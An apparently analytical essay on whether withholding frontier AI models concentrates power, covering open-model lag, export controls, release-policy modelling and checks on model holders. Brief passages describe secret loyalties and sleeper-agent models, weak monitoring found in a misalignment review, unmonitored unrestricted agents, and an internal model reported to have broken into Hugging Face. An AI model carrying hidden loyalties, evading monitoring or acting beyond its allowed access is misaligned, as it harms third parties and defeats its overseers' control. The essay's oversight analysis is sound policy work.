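A lag in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast models are improving. METR measures this with a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached time horizons of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

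Suppose that open models follow the same curve *L* months later. Their time horizon is then shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/3.6):

| Lag | Open models' tasks are shorter by | Open models' time horizon when the frontier is at 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 15.2 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 4.8 hours |
| 12 months | 10.1 times | 2.7 hours |

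With a six-month lag, open models would reach a time horizon of 27 hours in six months, but by then the frontier would be at about 86 hours, roughly 3.2 times as long. The value of a lag also depends on the pace of progress. If time horizons doubled every seven months, a six-month lag would leave the frontier's time horizon only 1.8 times as long as that of open models. Open developers could therefore keep the lag constant and still fall further behind in ability when progress speeds up.

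The example assumes that the doubling rate holds and that open models improve at the same rate as closed ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change either way would put the six-month ratio between about 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would change the hours in the table but not the ratios, provided it affected every model equally.

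The hours also do not describe ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained with clear criteria for success, and that the human times are for people with little prior knowledge of the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The ratio between open and closed models could still hold if messy work shortens both horizons by the same proportion. If it shortens those of open models more, the real gap is wider than the table suggests.

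A weaker model can also make up some of the difference by trying repeatedly. If an open model had a 30% chance of finding a particular software flaw on each attempt, it would have an 83% chance of finding it within five independent attempts. But attempts are not fully independent. METR found that GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and more attempts would have helped little with those.

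### Time to prepare or time to take control

AISI sees the lag as useful because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. Scott Alexander also finds the lag reassuring, and writes in Astral Codex Ten that defenders should have the advantage over attackers even after open models catch up. Both expect whoever has the lead to use it to protect everyone else.

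Preparation can also take longer than it seems. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender with a stronger closed model might find and fix a flaw first, but the fix would reveal the flaw to attackers who have only the open model. The lead then helps only if the update reaches users quickly.

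The more worrying view is that a short lead could become permanent if AI speeds up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, giving a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that, by a naive extrapolation, AI systems might be less than a year away from full recursive self-improvement, in which they build their own successors, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

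Suppose a closed developer is six months ahead and starts improving at twice the ordinary pace, while open developers continue as before. A year later, the closed developer has made two years of ordinary progress and the open developers have made one. The gap has tripled, from six months of ordinary progress to eighteen. But the lag as researchers usually measure it has risen only to nine months, because the closed developer passed the open developers' current level nine months ago. If the open developers get the same speedup six months after the closed developer, the lag stays at six months, but each of those months represents twice as much progress.

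The holder of the lead would still have to turn better models into something its rivals could not undo, such as control over weapons or the supply of chips. Armies and factories change more slowly than software, so a six-month lead seems too short for taking over a country at the current pace of research. It might be long enough if research accelerated sharply and the holder already had a government's cooperation. Public measurements do not show open models falling steadily further behind, but they would not reveal a runaway lead that a company kept secret.

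### Distillation, theft and published research

Capabilities can spread even when the developer publishes nothing. According to Anthropic, distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring China's best models within a few months of America's, though not level with them. Many of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation publish their weights, so the public eventually gets some of the withheld model's abilities.

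Outsiders can distill a model only if they can use it, so the lag measured so far may depend partly on the leading laboratories selling access to their best models. If the laboratories kept those models internal, as some of their employees have discussed, open developers would lose this shortcut just as the gap began to matter most.

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself instead of an imitation, and can take internal models as well as hosted ones. The thief catches up with the developer at once, then falls behind again as the developer trains successors, unless the thief can train successors too. Nobody else gains anything unless the thief publishes the weights, which a foreign government probably would not do.

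Published research helps every developer, including those that publish weights. According to Alexander, when OpenAI planned to be open in 2016, its critics expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with a model might have become a frontier laboratory. Computing power turned out to matter far more than they had assumed, but ideas are still valuable enough for companies to guard. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that might speed up other developers. The redactions also make it harder for outsiders to judge how far ahead Anthropic is.

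### Chips and the November rule

American export controls already kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but the companies could still rent time on them in other countries. On November 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against this, meant to keep companies from getting around the existing controls (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared that buyers would divert them. Companies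 based in the United States are exempt from this second requirement.

That month, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access entirely. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a licence requirement might not cut off access completely.

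Suppose such a delay lengthens the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year. If its models are always four months behind the frontier at release and nobody else publishes a better open model, the lag just before each new release would grow from ten months to sixteen. At METR's rate of progress, frontier models could then complete tasks about 22 times as long as the open model could, instead of 7 times. Other developers would probably narrow the gap by releasing models in between, but the rule applies to all Chinese companies, so several might slow down together.

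Commey points out that the rule cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. It would still affect later models, which puts two ways of limiting power in conflict. Amodei wants to keep chips from China so that its government cannot gain permanent military superiority. But the best open models are Chinese, so the same controls would also lengthen American laboratories' lead over the public, unless American open developers caught up.

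### Running many copies

Someone who has matched a withheld model still needs machines to run it. Commey reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. A university with 640 such chips could run ten copies of the model, while a company with 640,000 could run ten thousand. If both searched all the software in a country for flaws, the company could do in a day what would take the university almost three years.

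Buying more computing power is also becoming harder. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for running models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. Large companies that have already built or leased data centres are better placed in a shortage than newcomers.

Cheaper models reduce this disadvantage. AISI estimated that one long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, a defender could afford about 840 runs with V4-Pro but only 12 with Claude. However, V4-Pro got less far through the network than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. Its low price helps most with work that many weaker attempts can finish. Scale also matters less to a hospital checking only its own systems than to someone trying to match a large company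 everywhere.

### Who waits longest

The time a particular person waits for a model can differ from the lag between closed and open models. A hospital may need months to approve and install an open model that a criminal runs on the first day. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares the wait for sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, with the wait for defenders and for opportunistic attackers who would use only what was easy to get.

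In Commey's illustration, sophisticated adversaries find substitutes for a withheld model at a constant rate of 0.95 a year, and defenders at 0.70. At these rates, the adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute after a year, and the defenders about 50%. Publishing the model immediately would give both groups access at once, raising those chances by 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. The increase would be almost 100 points for opportunistic attackers, who have hardly any other way to get such a model.

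The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. If adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, publication adds about 3.7 times as much expected capability for adversaries as for defenders after a year, so withholding holds back adversaries more than defenders.

Commey also considers giving chosen defenders early access before publishing the weights, as supporters of staged release recommend. Early access gives defenders a head start only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ per year and early access lasts τ years, the chance of success is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, six months of early access succeeds about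 60% of the time. With slower defenders and faster adversaries, at rates of 0.5 and 4, a full year succeeds only 11% of the time.

To compare four release policies, Commey adds up the benefits of access and subtracts the harm from attacks and the one-time cost of releasing weights that nobody can recall. Later benefits and harms count for less. The scores are in arbitrary units, and a higher (less negative) score is better. Commey then repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the rates of substitution, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the value of having many defenders:

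| Policy | Score with baseline inputs | Share of combinations in which it scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for chosen defenders, then publication with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Sophisticated adversaries can remove safeguards, but in this model safeguards still help because they deter opportunistic attackers. Controlled access does best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

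Commey chose the inputs for illustration, and nobody has measured most of them, so the shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. The shares also depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access scores best in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges, but in 32.3% with wider ones. With the baseline inputs, the best period of early access is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed. Commey also assumes constant rates, which leaves out sudden changes that affect everyone, such as a ban on open weights after an attack.

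Commey's calculation is mainly about misuse by outsiders and never treats the laboratory that withholds the model as an adversary. It includes the risk that someone abuses control of the model only as part of a penalty for failures of controlled access, such as political capture, and the baseline sets that penalty to zero. Controlled access scores best in 25.8% of combinations when the penalty is in the lowest quarter of the range Commey tests, but in only 12.7% when it is in the highest quarter. Someone who fears the holder more than criminals would choose a high value, but no measurement shows how high it should be.

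## Checks on the holders of withheld models that do not need open weights

If open models arrive only after the holder of a withheld model has had time to act, other people have to restrain the holder in the meantime. They need to see what it is doing, and some of them need the power to refuse or stop it, even if the holder is a government. The June order against Fable 5 showed that American officials can stop an American company within hours, but they would be unlikely to issue such an order against themselves.

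### Forethought's remedies

In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought proposed that developers write rules against helping with a coup into their models' behaviour guidelines and into the terms of government contracts. Models would follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass security or build a secret loyalty into another model. By refusing illegal orders, they would provide some of the restraint that soldiers and officials provide now. Governments would also adopt rules that their AI should not serve a party's interests, that they should buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no one person should command enough of it to stage a coup.

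These refusals protect people only while the model's user doesn't control its weights. A government that used a hosted model would have to accept its refusals, but one that held the weights could remove them by further training, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. An AI company's executives could do the same, so Forethought wants security that even they can't bypass. The staff who ran that security would have to be willing to refuse their own chief executive.

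Buying from several suppliers also has limits. Suppose an army gets a third of its autonomous drones from each of three companies. A secret loyalty planted at one company would affect only a third of the drones, and the others could resist. But some past coups needed only a few battalions, so a third of the drones might be enough to seize power.

Forethought wants auditors to look for secret loyalties in the models themselves, their training data and the code used to train them. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. The closest thing to such an audit in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the company's own assessment that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. An executive who had planted a secret loyalty would have a strong reason to influence that assessment, so outsiders would need to examine the training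 data and code too.

To prevent exclusive access, Forethought proposes that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. Courts, legislatures, auditors and rival companies are obvious candidates. Before passing an emergency law, a legislature could use a model to work out how a president might abuse it, and an auditor could use one to search for secret loyalties. Anthropic chose its partners for Glasswing and could end their access. To avoid depending on the developer in this way, a court or legislature would need a legal right to use the model, and preferably its own machines to run it on.

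### Evaluators inside the laboratory

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

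Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this material in private and publish their conclusions. Anthropic was working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. Other developers may follow, because the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

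According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Other researchers cannot repeat a test if Anthropic has redacted the evidence behind it.

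The evaluators can publish a warning, but they can't order Anthropic to stop using a model. With access like an employee's, they might also miss the conduct that matters most for concentrated power, because employees don't normally see what their chief executive asks a model to do.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR also has only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic. METR accepts no money from AI companies for its services, but it accepts free use of their models for research. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at AI companies. Anthropic's own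 standard is that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects more broadly to letting the AI industry police itself. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning that competition. On this view, governments should change the incentives for every company instead of relying on the leader to restrain itself.

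### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's published reviews are better evidence of its independence than its finances or friendships. By November 2026 it had reviewed parts of two Anthropic risk reports, with a different degree of access each time:

| Review | Subject | What METR could see | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the February report | Automated research | The report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk was very low |
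| Of the August report, published October 20 | Misalignment, when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Risk was probably low, but the report was far from enough to rule out misalignment |
| Of the August report, published November 5 | Automated research | The internal version and extensive other non-public data | Risk was low, but models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

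Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their October review "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, because METR had engaged them before Anthropic offered employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, though METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

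The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of low risk for each more capable model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

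Even with this limited access, the reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. One incident that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report* involved unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

The November review dealt more with the pace of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement but could not overrule Anthropic. The review also came out 113 days after July 15, long enough for the time horizon of frontier models to roughly double at METR's estimated rate of progress.

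On the same day, METR published its assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, with much of the key evidence redacted. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might have interpreted it differently, but would have needed Anthropic's permission to see it.

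METR's criticism can change what a company tells the public. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR disagreed that Anthropic had made its case. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines METR had discussed, and it published its original and updated reviews together so that readers could compare them. Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic, but these reviews were more critical than one would expect from a captive auditor.

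However, a misalignment review is a poor check on the people who control a model. A model that obeyed Anthropic's leaders perfectly might do very well in such a review, whatever they used it for.

### Existing laws on internal use

Ordinary law already covers some abuses of an internal model. Hacking a competitor or bribing an official is illegal with or without AI. But prosecutors have to find out about the crime first, and few laws require a company to tell anyone how it uses a model internally.

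California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is the main American exception. The largest developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so officials learn more than the public does.

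The act protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An engineer in another department who discovers a secret loyalty may have less protection under the act.

The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A company could use a withheld model to gain influence over a legislature without causing such an incident. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activities of the federal government, so the act is weakest when a government holds the model.

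The EU's AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market. According to its recitals, which explain how to interpret the law, the duties on developers should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps build a commercial successor might fall outside that exemption, but the text is ambiguous. The act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

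Whistleblowers can help where official reports fail, but only if enough people know what is happening. Suppose 100 employees know about an illegal plan and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If AI does most of the work and only 10 employees know, the chance falls to about 26%. Reporting duties and whistleblower protections would therefore become less effective as companies automated their research, unless outsiders could also inspect what the AI agents had done.

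### Waiting periods

In November Amodei proposed making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei presented the wait as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and included it among five principles for legislation. The other four were risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast the frontier advances.

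Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), the wait begins after the company has trained a model that "advances the frontier" and applies to research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei considers it a small first step.

A wait before using a new model delays its successor by less than the length of the wait, because people can keep working with the old model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays the successor by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days, assuming the project lasts longer than the wait. With a model that doubled the pace, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the successor by 7 days, and a 90-day wait would delay it by 45. With one that made research five times as fast, the 90-day wait would delay it by 72 days. The rule therefore causes a longer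 delay as self-improvement becomes faster and more dangerous.

The delay could give open developers some time to catch up if their models were too weak to fall under the rule. It would also give evaluators time to examine a model before it helped design another. But METR's November review appeared well over 90 days after the date of the models it covered, so evaluators would have to work faster or start before training finished.

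A waiting period of this kind only restrains a company from using a model to improve the next one. Under Anthropic's trial, the company could still use the new model for hacking research or business strategy during the 14 days. Somebody would also have to check that staff were not using it to improve the next model, even informally. Embedded evaluators could do this, but under a voluntary scheme the company could still end the wait early. A law could prevent that, though a government that feared losing to China might exempt its own laboratories or grant a favoured company a waiver.

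Amodei hopes that voluntary restraint will spread because good job candidates prefer responsible companies. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's ability to set an example therefore depends partly on a lead that others might need protection from.

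Lotz reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligent systems may become, with shared safety standards as models improve. Such a limit could restrain a model's holder as well as its customers, provided it also applied to unreleased models.

### Anthropic's trust and founder share

A company's owners or directors could also stop its executives from abusing a model. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026), Anthropic's filing to go public leaves public shareholders with almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

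The trust is the more useful of the two checks on the founders. If they misused a model, the trust could elect directors willing to fire them, and the trustees would not lose money on shares of their own. The trust's power has no end date, but the rules that grant it can change.

The founder share protects the company from investors who want it to put profit first, but it also keeps power with the people outsiders may need to restrain. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they can all do so and keep the vote. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

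The trustees also have to know when to act. According to Mowshowitz, they could ask for an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so. They would have little power over a government that took control of the company's models or ordered the company to hand them over.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would give outsiders legal powers over frontier developers. None was yet law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in when outsiders would become involved and what else they could stop:

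| Proposal | What outsiders could see | What they could stop | Main weakness as a check on the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations of models | Dangerous models | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations, and models submitted for approval | Dangerous models, and the release of any advanced model without approval | A company needs no release approval for a model it never releases |
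| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluations, and work inside the company through government evaluators | Dangerous models, and capability growth beyond limits the government sets | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The SAFE AI Act would do most to reveal internal use, since its evaluators would work inside companies without needing an invitation. This answers much of Gyges's criticism of METR's position. The draft had one Republican backer. The act's 18-month delay is a serious drawback, because at the current rate the frontier's time horizon, as measured by METR, would double five times in that period, making it 32 times as long as when the act passed.

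The MONITOR Act is better suited to preventing misuse by customers than misuse by the company that holds the model. Requiring approval before release could encourage a company to keep its strongest models internal. The regulator might still block such a model under its general power over dangerous models, but it would first have to learn that the model existed and decide that internal use was dangerous.

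The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an internal model broke into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, that company could seek compensation. This liability is less relevant when executives use an obedient model to gain power, because the model's actions are then intended. Amodei wants regulation as well as existing liability, and thinks a company that complies with AI law should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent the largest harms.

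All three proposals would put the regulator under the president, so they would restrain a company much better than they would restrain a president who had sole use of its best model. Embedded evaluators might give such a president better information about what the company could do. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its own rules and the officials to enforce them. But a state would struggle to inspect a model that the federal government had classified. Congress and the courts would need direct access to information about federal use of AI, and staff able to understand it. Forethought recommends building this technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive.

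### Capture, copies and computing power

All these checks depend on institutions that the holder might take over. Anthropic can end an evaluator's access, a president can appoint a friendly regulator, and a legislature can repeal a law. Gyges makes the related point that voluntary oversight lasts only as long as the company allows it. People who have already downloaded published weights can keep using them whatever happens to those institutions. A check that officials cannot recall naturally appeals to someone who expects the government to be the danger.

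Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed protections while seizing power, but argues that no single person can remove all of them. A company can't abolish government oversight by itself, for example, and a government can't rewrite a company's technically enforced terms of service without the company's help. Other protections may be harder to remove once people rely on them and understand their purpose. Leaders might also never think seriously about seizing power if no clear opportunity arose.

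This reply works best when several independent institutions share control. If a president could replace the regulator but not the courts, the company's trustees or the governor of California, trying to remove every check would take time and attract attention. The reply works less well if the company and the president cooperate, because the company could change its terms of service and the president could stop the regulator from objecting. Forethought limits its analysis of remedies to democracies, which have more independent institutions.

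Published weights also restrain people less than their permanence suggests, because using them requires computing power. Forethought cites an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company might have the equivalent of about 100 million H100 AI chips. If AI were then as efficient as a human brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a model, while a university with 1,000 H100s could run between 10 and 100,000 copies of the same model.

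A withheld model could therefore be a more useful check, if the right institutions could use it, than a published model whose users lack computing power. If the law reserved 1% of that company's computing power for courts, legislatures and independent auditors, they could run between 10,000 and 100 million copies. They would still run far fewer than the company, but they could investigate much more than the university could. But the company or a government might cut off their access, while the university could keep running its own copies.

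Open weights alone also don't give people information about a withheld model's holder or the authority to stop it. A downloaded model might help a journalist analyse leaked documents, but someone would still have to leak them. It might also help an engineer repair a flaw that the holder was exploiting, if the engineer knew which systems were under attack. Courts and inspectors can demand this information, as long as they remain independent and officials obey them.

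Independent institutions, such as a court and an opposition-led legislative committee, could each keep a copy of a withheld model on computers that neither the company nor the president controlled. Each copy would be another target for thieves, and the institutions would need updates to keep up with the company's internal model. But they could keep using their copies if the company cut off its hosted service, without making a dangerous model available to everyone.
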